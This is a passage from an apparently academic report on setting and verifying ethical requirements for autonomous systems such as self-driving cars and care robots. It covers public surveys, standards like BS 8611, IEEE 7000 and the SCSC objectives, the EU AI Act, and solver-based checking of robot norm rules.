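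Asking experts introduces a different bias. *Towards Developing Socially Compliant Automated Vehicles* (2025) used a questionnaire to test a framework its researchers had proposed, and distributed it through transport research networks and at two engineering conferences. Experts recruited this way know what a car can detect and how quickly it can stop, but they have no special knowledge of how much danger a pedestrian should accept for someone else's convenience.

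Teychenié, Cloarec and Meyer-Waarden (2026), in *Trust in Moral Machines*, studied 300 people each in the United States, Mexico and China. They varied how autonomous a car was, how severe an accident was, and whether the car protected its passengers or minimised deaths. They then measured how much people trusted the car's performance. Measuring trust is useful to a manufacturer, but people may trust a car to protect them and still think it treats everyone else badly.

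### What surveys can tell a developer

The engineers object that a real car never has the certainty these dilemmas assume, and their objection applies to the surveys too. Bonnefon and colleagues ask whether a car may swerve into a wall to avoid a motorcyclist because its passenger is more likely to survive than the motorcyclist. Someone who would sacrifice one person to save five might well refuse if the car were only 60 per cent sure that the five were people. Awad and colleagues concede that certainty is unrealistic but say they needed to assume it to keep the study manageable.

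They also concede that their visitors volunteered and may not represent their countries. However, the clusters resemble those in earlier research on culture, which makes it less likely that the differences between countries are accidental. The visitors probably also resemble the internet users who would adopt self-driving cars first, but this is a weaker defence because the cars will also drive past people who never go online.

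Others besides engineers think that crash dilemmas are the wrong decisions to study. *Ethical Crashing and Safety Requirements of Autonomous Vehicles* argues that philosophers should study the safety requirements that society should demand instead of unavoidable crashes. Veljko Dubljević, a researcher quoted in AlphaGalileo's *A New Test Can Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions*, notes that accidents often stem from low-stakes decisions such as slightly exceeding the speed limit. *Morality on the road* (2025) accordingly uses short descriptions of everyday driving, which brings its questions closer to what developers have to decide.

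Better survey questions would not show that the majority is right. In the Moral Machine survey, people in countries with more economic inequality showed a stronger preference for sparing characters of high status, but it would be strange to conclude that cars in those countries should sacrifice the poor. Germany's ban on weighing age conflicts with a strong preference in the survey, but it may still be justified because a majority could hold an unfair view of the elderly.

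Some researchers want to base machine ethics on what people choose. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* quotes the view that any ethical decision system should be based on the decisions people make in the same context. *Goodness behind a wheel* describes a more cautious "hybrid" method, which combines the intuitions of ordinary people with expert judgement. Awad and colleagues don't think governments must follow the majority, but they warn that people who reject the rules may refuse to buy self-driving cars or share the road with them, and that a government that gives children no priority should expect a backlash when a car kills one. These risks are a good reason to find out what people think and to explain any departure from it.

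### Shared principles and different behaviour

Participants at a workshop in York informally favoured a common framework of ethical principles that could be applied flexibly, though one meeting is slight evidence of what specialists think in general. Porter, Habli and McDermid (2024) take a related approach in *A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems*. They use principles to argue that a particular system would be ethically acceptable in a well-defined context.

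People who accept the same principles can still want different behaviour if the principles are not ranked, as in Britain's draft driving principles. Charisi and colleagues describe software that ranks principles such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property", then chooses the action that violates them least according to that ranking. With a different ranking, the software may act differently in the same situation.

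Suppose two care homes buy the same model of robot and instruct it to prevent injury and respect privacy. One night, the robot in each home detects a thud behind a closed bathroom door. It opens the door in the home that ranks preventing injury first, but knocks and calls a nurse in the home that ranks privacy first. Both homes can truthfully say they follow the agreed principles, so someone who values her privacy has good reason to ask about the ranking before she moves in.

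People may sign up to a flexible framework because it commits them to so little. A common list of principles is still useful if every developer has to explain how its system ranks them, because outsiders can then compare the answers. The list would also have to give developers less choice where their systems interact. Menon and Alexander warn that systems built on different ethical imperatives may not be able to coexist in an ethically compatible way. If one car gives way to protect others and another always protects its own passengers, the people in the first car will bear more of the risk.

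### Whether a requirement has to wait for consensus

The argument that nobody can set a requirement because people disagree about the right behaviour depends on two assumptions. The first is that people do disagree, and the second is that a requirement is possible only when they agree.

People disagree about how a system should behave in many situations, but they agree in many others. Hardly anyone thinks that a self-driving car should ignore a pedestrian on a crossing. People who disagree about the best behaviour may still agree on what to rule out. A family may argue over the care robot's four-minute limit, but none of them would want it to wait an hour while someone lay unconscious. A developer can write a requirement that rules out an hour's wait while the family continues to argue about the rest.

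Requirements can be set without agreement on the right behaviour. The British government kept its driving standard although more than a third of respondents opposed it. Towns set 20 mph limits that many drivers dislike. Drivers can obey a limit, and the police can enforce it, without everyone believing it is right.

The objection is more plausible as a claim about fairness. A pedestrian might say that the government has no right to impose a disputed view of how much danger she should face. But she will face some danger whether or not the government sets a rule. Without a rule, the developer decides how much, and she will probably find that decision harder to discover or change.

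A system in use behaves in some way even if nobody has decided how it should. Screening software needs a threshold to refer patients, so if nobody has debated the number, an engineer has picked one or kept a default. A car with no instructions about sharing risk between a truck and a small car still has to take some position in the lane. If its developers programmed it only to minimise its own passengers' risk, it would move towards the small car, and they would have favoured the passengers without deciding how the risk should be shared.

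A system that learns from examples may have no rule written in its code. Its behaviour still depends on the examples its developers chose and on what they rewarded during training. The developers may not know what rule it has learned, which makes it more important to decide what behaviour to test for.

The remaining option is to keep the system out of use until people agree. Campaigners take roughly this position on weapons that target people, and deep disagreement can be a good reason for a ban or strict limits. But a ban is also a requirement that some people will oppose, and any harm it does depends on what happens without the system. For example, patients in a region with no doctors might want a diagnostic program that was kept out of use because other people had doubts about it.

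## Who sets the target behaviour, and what standards prescribe

If a system goes into use before people agree on how it should behave, somebody has to decide its target behaviour. Charisi and colleagues suggest that regulators and standards bodies can set requirements for every product, designers can add stricter rules of their own, and users can enter their preferences. People can also copy a human standard, ask a panel of citizens, settle for a rule that all sides accept, or keep the system out of situations they disagree about. Most products will probably need more than one of these.

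### Copying a human standard

Britain chose the careful and competent driver as its standard for self-driving cars. The government decides which kind of driver the cars must match, and courts and examiners supply most of the detail. Developers get a standard straight away, and the public knows roughly what it means.

The approach works best where people do the job in much the same way. The *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* note that the average behaviour of highly trained people who follow procedures, such as nuclear plant operators, may be simpler to describe than that of drivers, who vary with age, experience and country.

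A UN regulation on automated lane keeping avoids this problem for one task by including a model of a competent and careful driver. When another car cuts in, the modelled driver needs 0.4 seconds to perceive the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. If that driver could have avoided the collision, the automated car must avoid it too. The model makes the standard testable, but people seldom have ethical disputes about reaction times, and the model wouldn't help a developer decide how close to pass a small car.

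A standard based on human performance is no use where no human does the job, and it can reproduce human faults. Goddard, Kahn and Adkins found in 2015 that black pedestrians in Portland, Oregon, waited about a third longer than white ones for drivers to let them cross. The workshop's participants also warned that autonomous systems might have fewer everyday accidents than people but a greater potential for catastrophe, which a comparison of accident rates can hide. For example, a hacker who took control of a whole fleet could cause more harm in an hour than the fleet's ordinary collisions would in years.

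### Laws and citizens' juries

A legislature or regulator can impose one rule on everybody. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* gives the example of German law, under which drivers could not break the speed limit even in a life-threatening emergency, because nobody should endanger one person to save another. A robotaxi developer therefore doesn't have to decide whether the car should speed when a passenger has a heart attack. People who disagree with the law can campaign to change it, and meanwhile every company's cars follow the same rule.

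Setting the target behaviour by law suits conflicts between strangers who have to share a road or a shipping lane. But laws change slowly, are often vague, and apply only where they have been adopted. A ship built to an international recommendation may be unacceptable in a country that has not adopted it.

Regulators may also know too little about the technology. The Norwegian Maritime Authority has joined several autonomous ship projects to learn about the technology, but some regulators elsewhere have to stay out of such projects to remain impartial. The *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* also warn that regulators may prefer utilitarian ethics because it translates easily into cost-benefit analysis, even where other theories are equally relevant. The workshop participants still concluded that regulators must set some ethical requirements.

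A regulator can ask the public first. In 2019, 36 people sat on two citizens' juries in Coventry and Manchester. They weighed a more accurate AI system that could not explain its decisions against a less accurate one that could. Most put accuracy first for diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients, while most wanted explanations for decisions in recruitment and criminal justice. The jurors heard from experts and argued with each other over several days, so their answers are better evidence of considered opinion than a quick survey.

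A jury usually only advises, and a government can ignore it. Another 36 people might answer differently, and whoever chooses the witnesses can influence the result. Juries are most useful when the facts are fairly clear and the dispute is about values, as with the threshold for a cancer screening program.

### Agreeing for different reasons

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "incompletely theorised agreement" for cases where people support the same rule for different reasons. Suppose a rule requires a care robot to say aloud when it starts recording. The user wants the rule for his privacy, the nurse wants it because the user is more likely to trust a robot that doesn't surprise him, and the manufacturer wants it because it fears lawsuits. They can agree on the rule without agreeing on what privacy is for.

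Such agreements are usually narrow, and often cover only a minimum requirement or a ban. They can also break down when circumstances change. If a new law let the manufacturer record without warning, it would lose its reason for supporting the announcement, even though the user's reason would remain. The agreement also leaves out anyone who took no part in it, such as a visitor who doesn't want the robot to record her at all.

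### User settings and declared choices

User settings suit choices that mainly affect the user, such as how often a robot reminds them to take their tablets. Charisi and colleagues think users mainly want a system that follows their own ethical norms, within the limits of what their society considers legal and ethical. But it isn't always clear whose norms the system should follow. In a poll they cite, whether a care robot should bring an alcoholic a drink depended on who owned the robot. A hospital might reasonably refuse to let its robot serve him alcohol, even if he could reasonably expect a robot he had bought to obey him.

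In 2017, Giuseppe Contissa and colleagues proposed an "ethical knob" that would let a car's passengers choose how far it favoured them over other people in a crash. This would make the passengers answerable for the choice, but the people most at risk from it would be outside the car. Charisi and colleagues suggest dividing decisions by what is at stake, so that a system could follow a fixed policy when someone might die and learn its owner's preferences for decisions about personal autonomy. The manufacturer would still influence the decisions left to owners, because many people never change a default setting.

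If nobody else has set the target behaviour, the developer has to choose it, and can at least publish the choice. This is quick, and it may be enough when little is at stake and customers can buy a different product, but it is less satisfactory for bystanders, who are not customers. In 2016, a manager at Mercedes-Benz told the magazine *Car and Driver* that the company's self-driving cars would save the people inside first. After public criticism, Mercedes-Benz's parent company, Daimler, said that neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to weigh the value of human lives.

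The manager's statement gave people outside the cars a chance to object, which they would not have had if the rule had existed only in the software. Other manufacturers may also have learned from it to keep quiet. If so, companies will not disclose their most disputed choices unless a regulator makes them.

### Keeping the system out of the disputed situation

If people cannot agree how a delivery robot should behave in a school playground, its operator can keep it off school grounds. The developer and the regulator set the limits, which may cover places, times of day and weather. This works when the dispute is about a particular setting and the robot can reliably detect the boundary.

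Restricting a vehicle's operating conditions doesn't work for situations that can arise anywhere. In June 2022, according to the *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, more than half a dozen robotaxis stopped in the middle of a San Francisco street and blocked it for a couple of hours until employees moved them. That September, another stopped on the streetcar tracks and held up 140 passengers for seven minutes. The cars were operating under restricted conditions. A vehicle can also find itself outside its permitted conditions, for example when heavy rain begins during a journey, so somebody still has to specify what it should do then.

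Some developers limit the system by handing difficult cases to a person, who may not be ready to take over. In 2018, a test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. It had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but relied on its human operator, who was looking at a phone, to intervene. Limits also exclude people who might benefit. If a robotaxi company avoids a district because its streets are difficult, the residents may press it to expand, which reopens the dispute over how the car should behave there.

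### Whether a fair procedure is enough

Any of these methods can leave people living with a rule they think is wrong. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron develops one defence of this in *Law and Disagreement* (1999), starting from the need for a common rule. Two self-driving cars that meet at a narrow bridge, for example, need the same rule for which gives way. Thoughtful people may still disagree about the best rule after hearing all the arguments. If a developer could impose its view because it believed it was right, everyone else could claim the same privilege. A procedure that gives each person an equal say treats them all as equals, including those whose view loses.

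But a fair procedure can authorise a bad rule. Suppose a town holds a fair vote and lets delivery robots take up the full width of its pavements. Wheelchair users, who make up 2 per cent of the voters, are outvoted and can no longer get to the shops. They had the same vote as everyone else, but that does not seem to make the rule acceptable. The philosopher David Estlund points out that tossing a coin is fair too. If fairness were all that mattered, voters would have no reason to hear evidence first. They want evidence because they think some rules are better than others and want a procedure that tends to find them.

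A defender of fair procedure can reply that a rule can be binding without being right, as a speed limit is for drivers who dislike it. This is a good reply when the rule does the losing side only modest harm and they can try to change it later. It is much weaker when the same people keep losing, or when they lose something they cannot do without, which is why many democracies protect some rights from being changed by an ordinary vote. People disagree about those rights too, so in practice a society has to start from the courts and constitution it already has.

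Civilians near a battlefield have no vote in the country whose weapons may kill them, and future generations cannot take part in a decision about nuclear waste. No procedure that leaves these people out can be fair to them, so any rule that affects them has to be justified by its content.

### What standards cover

Standards committees also make decisions that affect people who had no say. A standard is a document in which a panel of experts sets out how to design, test or describe a product. Most standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has developed nearly 900 for the automotive sector alone. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* finds that most existing standards contain little or nothing about autonomy, and that regulators never use many of them.

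Four documents deal more directly with autonomous systems or robots. Applying them to a hypothetical robot, which reminds a man with dementia to take his tablets and speaks in a warm human voice, shows how much each document leaves to the developer.

### BS 8611

BSI, Britain's national standards body, published BS 8611 in 2016 and replaced it with the current edition on 27 March 2023. BSI said it was revising the guide because new types of robot had brought new ethical issues and hazards. *BS 8611:2023* (2023) covers ethical hazards and leaves ordinary safety to safety standards. The RAIN principles for nuclear robots took the term "ethical hazards" from the first edition.

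The earlier edition, BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), has clauses on ethical risk assessment, guidelines, design and verification. Its main table lists ethical hazards, with ways to reduce each one and check the result. For deception, it advises designers to avoid misleading people through the robot's behaviour or appearance, and to test this with users. The 2023 edition updated the table and the clauses on guidelines and verification.

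Suppose the man comes to believe that the robot is a nurse called Anne. A designer who works through the standard should notice this hazard and test for it, but she still has to decide whether the robot should correct him. If it does, he may be upset several times a day, and if it doesn't, it takes part in a deception that helps him take his medicine. Charisi and colleagues observed that the 2016 edition identifies the issues that call for ethical decisions but does not prescribe the ethical requirements.

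### IEEE 7000 and IEEE 7001

The current edition of IEEE 7000 (2021) sets out a process for identifying the values at stake and turning them into requirements. To elicit values, the development team asks people the system may affect about its benefits and harms, the duties it might breach, and its effect on people's character. These questions correspond to the three main families of ethical theory. The team then ranks the values, records them in a register and derives requirements from them, so that a reviewer can trace each requirement to a value.

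The man might say he likes the companionship, while his daughter might want him to know the truth. The care home might mostly want him to take his tablets without needing a nurse. The company has to rank these values, but the standard does not say how. Two companies could follow the process equally well, and one could build a robot that answers to "Anne" while the other built one that tells him every morning that it is a robot.

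IEEE 7001, also from 2021, defines measurable, testable levels of transparency for five groups of people, including users, bystanders and accident investigators (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023, *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*). A developer can use the levels to assess an existing system or to specify a new one.

For users, the scale runs from 0 to 5. Level 1 requires a manual, and level 2 requires interactive training. At level 3, the user can ask the robot why it has just done something, and at level 4 the user can ask what it would do in a given situation. At level 5, the robot explains its behaviour continuously and adapts the explanation to what the user needs to know. A tester can check level 3 by waiting for the robot to ring the doctor and then asking it why.

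The developer still has to choose a level for each group. A robot that answered every question might tell a visitor about the man's illness. A high level shows that people can find out what the robot does, but not that it behaves well, since it could clearly explain that it always pretends to be Anne.

### The Safety-Critical Systems Club's objectives

The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) publishes objectives for all domains, most recently in *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024). The guidance sometimes uses words such as "appropriate" and "suitable" so that it applies widely, and developers have to describe and justify what these mean for their own system.

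One objective in the third edition (SCSC, 2022) is that "Acceptably safe behaviour for the platform is defined", where the platform is the complete system. To meet it, the developer can start by listing unsafe outcomes. SCSC suggests focusing on the behaviour of the whole system, such as a vehicle stopping too late, rather than that of a component, such as brakes acting too late.

The developer then has to identify the situations in which each outcome is dangerous, and give some reason to believe that the list covers all the relevant ones. The developer may also need to define a safe state, in which the system can remain for a long time. SCSC points out that this can be difficult, because a stationary car may not be safe in a motorway lane or on a level crossing.

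If the reminder robot cannot tell whether the man has taken his tablet, it could lock the dispenser. This would prevent a double dose, but he might miss a tablet that prevents seizures. The objective requires the developer to define safe behaviour here, but does not determine which risk matters more.

Developers can do less work and provide less evidence for less critical systems, but SCSC expects them to address every objective. Several projects had used the objectives by 2022, though SCSC did not yet consider them "proven through use". The objectives cover safety rather than ethics as a whole, but SCSC suggests treating an unsafe event as a loss to at least one person or group with a stake in the system, which could help a developer notice harm to people who never use it.

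### The EU's AI Act

Unlike voluntary standards, the AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, is legally binding. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for recruitment, policing and running critical infrastructure, as well as AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Providers of these systems must manage risks, use suitable data, and keep records and technical documentation. They must also give clear instructions to the organisations that use the system, make it accurate, robust and secure, and design it so that people can oversee it.

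These duties leave many ethical choices open. Providers must reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights until the remaining risk is acceptable, but the Act does not set a general level of acceptable risk. Human supervisors must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts "in a safe state". As with SCSC's objective, someone still has to decide what counts as a safe state for a car on a level crossing or a robot with a locked dispenser.

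The Act excludes systems that are only for military use and leaves most of the detailed rules for cars, aircraft, ships and trains to the laws that already govern them. Even a general law therefore relies heavily on rules for particular domains.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and a year later for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. The law moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

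The delay was partly because the supporting standards were late. A provider that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, but following a draft does not give the same legal protection. The European Commission had asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to finish the standards by April 2025. They missed that date, and in October 2025 they announced measures to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026.

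In 2021, the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that these standards bodies, which have little experience of fundamental rights, would do much of the real rule-making under the Act. Technical committees can sensibly decide how to measure an error rate, but they are poorly placed to decide who should bear the errors, because companies can more easily afford to send experts to the meetings than patients or pedestrians can.

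### One standard for all domains, or one for each

The case for a general standard is largely practical. In *SCSC Autonomous Systems Safety Working Group*, the terms of reference for the group that wrote the objectives, Alexander (2018) accepted that domains differ in their details and standards but thought that many of the underlying challenges appeared similar. SCSC's *Safety of AI / Autonomous Systems Working Group* still expects that common approaches to the core problems will be possible. For example, a self-driving car and a diagnostic program both need checks on their inputs, and engineers shouldn't have to invent a method twice. A general standard can also cover a new product that belongs to no established domain.

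The disadvantage of a general standard is that a rule for both a car and a diagnostic program has to leave out whatever differs between them. Such a rule uses words like "appropriate", which leave most of the ethical decision to the developer. A domain standard can be more specific because the people writing it know the baseline, the existing law and who is at risk. A standard for autonomous vehicles, for example, can specify how much room to give a cyclist.

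Nallur takes the second view, and wants researchers to start with an ethics for each domain. Engineers could then make progress without first settling which moral theory is true. But most of the attempts he surveyed came from very few domains, so people in other fields would have little to build on.

Domains also vary internally and overlap. Defence includes both missiles and mine-clearing robots, and a hospital's delivery robot may have to cross a public road. Nallur wants the same machine to handle different contexts by adjusting its confidence in each ethical theory. He also wants it to cope with other machines that follow different ethical standards. None of the methods he surveyed was robust enough across several situations.

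An industry that writes its own ethical standards may also favour its customers over bystanders. Where standards are missing or immature, Chance and colleagues recommend that expert steering groups set priorities for each domain or application. These groups would be fairer if some members represented people outside the industry.

Menon and Alexander expect ethical requirements to differ between domains. Both are also among the 18 contributors to *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (Alexander, Asgari and colleagues, 2020), an earlier edition of the objectives for all domains. These positions are consistent because developers in different domains can use the same method and reach different decisions. The table shows one possible way to divide the work.

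| Level | Suitable contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General standard | Shared terms, methods for finding ethical hazards, tests of transparency, and a duty to record who made each disputed decision and why | Every developer checks whether users mistake its robot for a person |
| Domain standard or regulation | The baseline, limits on risk transfer, and behaviour that has to be the same across products | All robotaxis in a country treat a dark traffic signal in the same way |
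| Individual product | Operating conditions, user settings, and choices that the other levels leave open | A care home chooses how often its robots repeat a reminder |

Some choices may need to pass from companies to regulators as a technology spreads. When one company runs a few robotaxis, it can reasonably decide how they should respond to a power cut. Once several large fleets share a city, cars that follow different rules may block one another and delay people who aren't customers of any of the companies. A regulator then has a good reason to set one rule for all the fleets.

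## Writing norms as rules that can be checked

Once somebody has chosen a target behaviour, engineers have to write it in a form that a machine can follow and a tester can check. Researchers at the universities of York and Toronto, among others, have developed a method for writing social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) norms as rules. Each rule has a trigger, a required response and, where necessary, exceptions. The care robot's four-minute rule about calling for help after a fall is one example.

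### From a principle to a finished rule

In *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022) describe a five-stage process for turning principles into rules. A team chooses the principles that matter for its robot, matches them to the robot's capabilities and writes preliminary rules. The team then looks for ways these rules could cause harm or offence, resolves the conflicts it can, and adds exceptions. One principle can produce many rules. For example, Townsend and colleagues use dignity to derive rules that the robot should address a user by her preferred title, let her make her own tea if she wants to, and help her put on religious clothing.

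Several of these researchers use a rule about curtains as an example. A woman who finds it hard to get up asks her robot to open the curtains. The principle is autonomy, because people should be able to decide such things in their own homes. The robot needs to be able to recognise the request and open the curtains, and the preliminary rule is that it opens them when she asks. Like the four-minute rule, this rule needs a time limit to be testable, because without one the robot could delay indefinitely without breaking it. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) sets the limit at 30 minutes.

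The team then asks when opening the curtains would be wrong. If the user is undressed, people in the street might see her, so the team adds an exception for privacy. But she may be highly distressed, perhaps because closed curtains make her feel trapped, so the team adds another exception. The finished rule is:

*When the user asks for the curtains to be opened, the robot opens them within 30 minutes, unless she is undressed, in which case it leaves them closed and explains why, unless she is highly distressed, in which case it opens them.*

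Some users may still dislike this rule. A woman on the tenth floor might not care whether she is dressed, and might resent a robot that refuses her request. The robot also needs new capabilities to apply the exceptions. To tell whether she is undressed, it probably needs a camera in her bedroom, which threatens the privacy the exception was meant to protect. If a team can't find an acceptable combination of rules and capabilities, Calinescu and colleagues think it should cancel the project, and they count this as a good outcome.

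"Unless" can cause trouble when a computer has to interpret it. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) points out that earlier work treated it as a kind of "or". With two exceptions, there are then two ways to read the curtain rule:

- the curtains open, or she is undressed, or she is distressed
- the curtains open or she is undressed, and also the curtains open or she is distressed.

If she is undressed but calm and the robot keeps the curtains closed, it has obeyed the rule on one reading and broken it on the other. The paper avoids this ambiguity by giving each exception its own response, as in the finished rule above. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) similarly gives the rules a precise logical form, so developers can use standard reasoning software that already runs on robots.

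*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a process in which the team revises its rules with experts and other affected people until it has addressed every concern they identified and resolved every conflict. Townsend and colleagues are less optimistic that discussion will achieve this. They think discussion makes the result more legitimate but may also reveal deeper disagreement, and that people may have to live with some moral conflicts.

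### How a check finds a conflict

Two of the rules for Calinescu and colleagues' prototype care robot can conflict, although they look compatible. When the smoke alarm sounds, the robot must call emergency support within two minutes. When a user has fallen and does not assent to a call, the robot must not call for four minutes.

Suppose the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds one minute later. The fire rule requires a call between minute 1 and minute 3, but the refusal rule forbids any call until after minute 4, so the robot must break one of them.

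A set of statements is satisfiable if all of them can be true together. If *c* is the minute of the call, the fire rule requires 1 ≤ *c* ≤ 3 and the refusal rule requires *c* > 4. No value of *c* meets both conditions, so the rules are unsatisfiable in this situation. A program called a solver can prove this.

Feng and colleagues' tool translates the rules into logic and searches for situations in which one rule requires an action while others forbid it for the whole time allowed, so nobody has to think of a situation such as a fire beforehand. It then works back through the solver's proof and highlights the clauses responsible, so that a nurse or lawyer can see the problem without reading logic. The tool doesn't find every conflict, because some arise only through a longer chain of rules.

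The team could remove this conflict in several ways.

| Repair | User refuses help and there is no fire | Smoke alarm sounds a minute after the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Shorten the ban on calling to one minute | The robot may call after one minute | The robot calls within two minutes |
| Keep the four-minute ban but lift it if the alarm sounds | The robot waits four minutes | The robot calls within two minutes |
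| Keep the four-minute ban and drop the fire call for a user who has refused help | The robot waits four minutes | The robot waits until the ban ends |

Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban. This would protect the user's refusal for less time even when there is no fire, so lifting the ban only during a fire seems better. Dropping the fire call would be a terrible choice, since she and her neighbours might die. All three repairs make the two rules compatible, so a solver would accept any of them. A solver can show that two norms conflict, but people have to decide which should take priority. The Andersons' program for patients who refuse medication does choose between duties, but it learned how from ethicists' answers.

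### Gaps and rules that forbid too much

The same technique can show that a set of rules prevents something the robot is supposed to do. Suppose a robot must call for support within 10 minutes of a user's fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of calling. It must then leave within 25 minutes of the fall. If the team also wants it to stay for at least 30 minutes after the fall, the solver will report that this is impossible.

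The refusal rule has a more serious fault of this kind because it also covers a user who is unconscious. Calinescu and colleagues changed the exception so that it applies only if the user is responsive. The robot therefore also needs to be able to check responsiveness, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and detecting whether anyone answers.

To look for gaps, the team describes a harm and uses the solver to check whether it could happen while the robot obeys every rule. A satisfiable result means the rules have a gap, and the solver's solution is an example of how the harm could occur. The tool can also identify a redundant rule, which adds nothing to the others. Redundancy is harmless at first, but if someone later changes one copy of a requirement but not the other, the two may conflict.

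### How well the tools work

Feng and colleagues tried their tool on nine projects, including care robots, a drone that looks for tree diseases, and a system that directs patients through an emergency department. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote 233 rules between them. They reviewed the rules by hand before using the tool, which took less than a minute per project.

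It still found 20 conflicts that arise only in particular situations, eight redundant rules and two cases where the rules stopped the system from doing its job. More than half of the faults were gaps. The paper's totals range from 62 to 68 faults. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) gives only 40 for what appears to be the same set of rules, so the exact number is uncertain.

The conflicts would have been hard to find by hand because each involved two or three rules and depended on two or three of the at least 20 facts that the system could measure. The gaps required more discussion. In one project, the participants had to decide whether letting patients disconnect their health sensors was a harm. A solver can show that the rules allow disconnection, but someone who values patients' freedom might want the rules to allow it.

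The evaluation is encouraging but not independent, because the people who wrote the rules also co-wrote the paper, although they worked separately from the co-authors who built the tool. The evaluation also had no comparison group. Kolyakov and colleagues later compared two versions of the tool by having a philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer use both. All four resolved problems faster with the newer version, which showed them less irrelevant information. Four people are too few to estimate how much faster other users would be.

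### Help from language models

A solver can miss a conflict between rules because it doesn't process the meaning of their words. In *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024), one rule requires a system to mute its notifications when the battery is low, and another requires it to send the user a warning. Existing tools found no conflict because they treated "mute notifications" and "send warning" as unrelated labels. The solver could detect the conflict after the language model GPT-4 suggested that the two actions contradict each other. Because language models make mistakes, another program removes logically inconsistent suggestions, and people check the rest.

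Language models can also suggest repairs. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) reports a test in which two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology tried to repair sets of rules with deliberate faults. Each group repaired all four faults within the 25-minute limit when a language model explained each conflict and suggested two ways to fix it, but only two without the model.

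Each group used the language model first and then worked on a different set of rules without it. Tiredness could therefore explain some of the difference, although practice should have helped with the second set. The study measured whether the rules became consistent, but did not test whether the repairs were ethically sound. Dropping the fire call, for example, would also have removed the conflict. The model's suggestions are useful as options if the people responsible for the rules consider how each would affect the user.

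### Blocking forbidden actions

A consistent set of rules has no effect until something makes the robot follow it. Designers can have each action the control software proposes checked before the machine carries it out. Ronald Arkin's ethical governor does this for weapons. It allows an attack only if no coded prohibition applies and at least one order requires the attack. In a simulation Arkin's team published in 2009, an armed aircraft found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the strike because the site was protected.

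A governor that is programmed without mistakes and cannot be bypassed guarantees that the machine never takes an action the rules forbid, given the facts the governor receives. But those facts come from other software. If the vision system labels the cemetery as a car park, the governor will permit the attack. The governor also depends on lawyers and programmers to turn the law of armed conflict into correct rules, which is hardest for judgements such as proportionality.

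Blocking is less useful when the norm requires an action. A governor can stop a care robot from calling an ambulance against the user's wishes, but if the robot never proposes a call, the governor has nothing to check. Calinescu and colleagues' design therefore continuously monitors events such as falls and alarms. The design keeps the monitoring rules separate from the rest of the robot's software, so developers can update a rule about consent without retraining the whole robot.

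A robot can also fail even though each step is acceptable. In 2014, Alan Winfield and colleagues built one that predicted the consequences of its possible actions and tried to stop other robots, which stood in for people, from falling into a hole. It always rescued a single robot in danger, but when two were in danger at once, it saved neither in 14 of 33 trials because it kept reconsidering which to help until it was too late. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and Winfield later built a version of the robot's ethical layer that they could analyse with a model checker, a program that explores every state a design can reach.

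### Proving that a component makes the specified choice

Testing shows what a machine did in the situations tested. Formal verification aims to prove that a design meets a requirement in every situation that a mathematical model of the design covers. In 2016, Dennis, Fisher, Marija Slavkovik and Matt Webster applied formal verification to a program that makes ethical choices for an uncrewed aircraft. Like the software that Charisi and colleagues describe, the program chooses the option that least violates a ranked list of principles. Its developers label each possible plan with the principles it would violate.

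Suppose an autonomous aircraft has an engine failure and can land either in a field of sheep or on a road with a car on it. If harming people ranks as worse than harming animals, its program should choose the field. A model checker can check every combination of beliefs the program might hold about its options to confirm that it always follows the ranking. Ten yes-or-no beliefs give 1,024 combinations, which a computer can check easily. Thirty give more than a billion, so developers have to keep the decision component simple or find ways to treat many cases as one.

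This proof covers the aircraft's choice but not the accuracy of the information behind it. If the camera misses a family among the sheep, the aircraft will land on them and the proof will still be valid. The proof also takes the ranking and the labels as given, so someone who thinks the aircraft should never endanger anyone outside it could accept the mathematics and still reject the behaviour.

Developers can also verify timing. In one design for the care robot, the engineers had mistakenly given priority to finishing the current task. Calinescu and colleagues' verification tool found that if the user fell while the robot was fetching ingredients for dinner, the robot would take five minutes to call for help, exceeding the four-minute limit. The engineers could correct this before anyone was hurt. The tool analyses a model of the robot, so its results are only as accurate as that model.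 Other tools can reduce the risk of a mismatch between the model and the robot by generating the robot's code directly from the model.

Leahy and colleagues explain why such proofs are difficult to extend to a complete system. A requirement to stop at least ten feet from a pedestrian depends on how the vehicle detects the pedestrian, decides what to do, and brakes. Engineers describe these steps in different ways, so they may verify each one and still be unable to prove that the vehicle will stop in time.

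### Rules that need judgement

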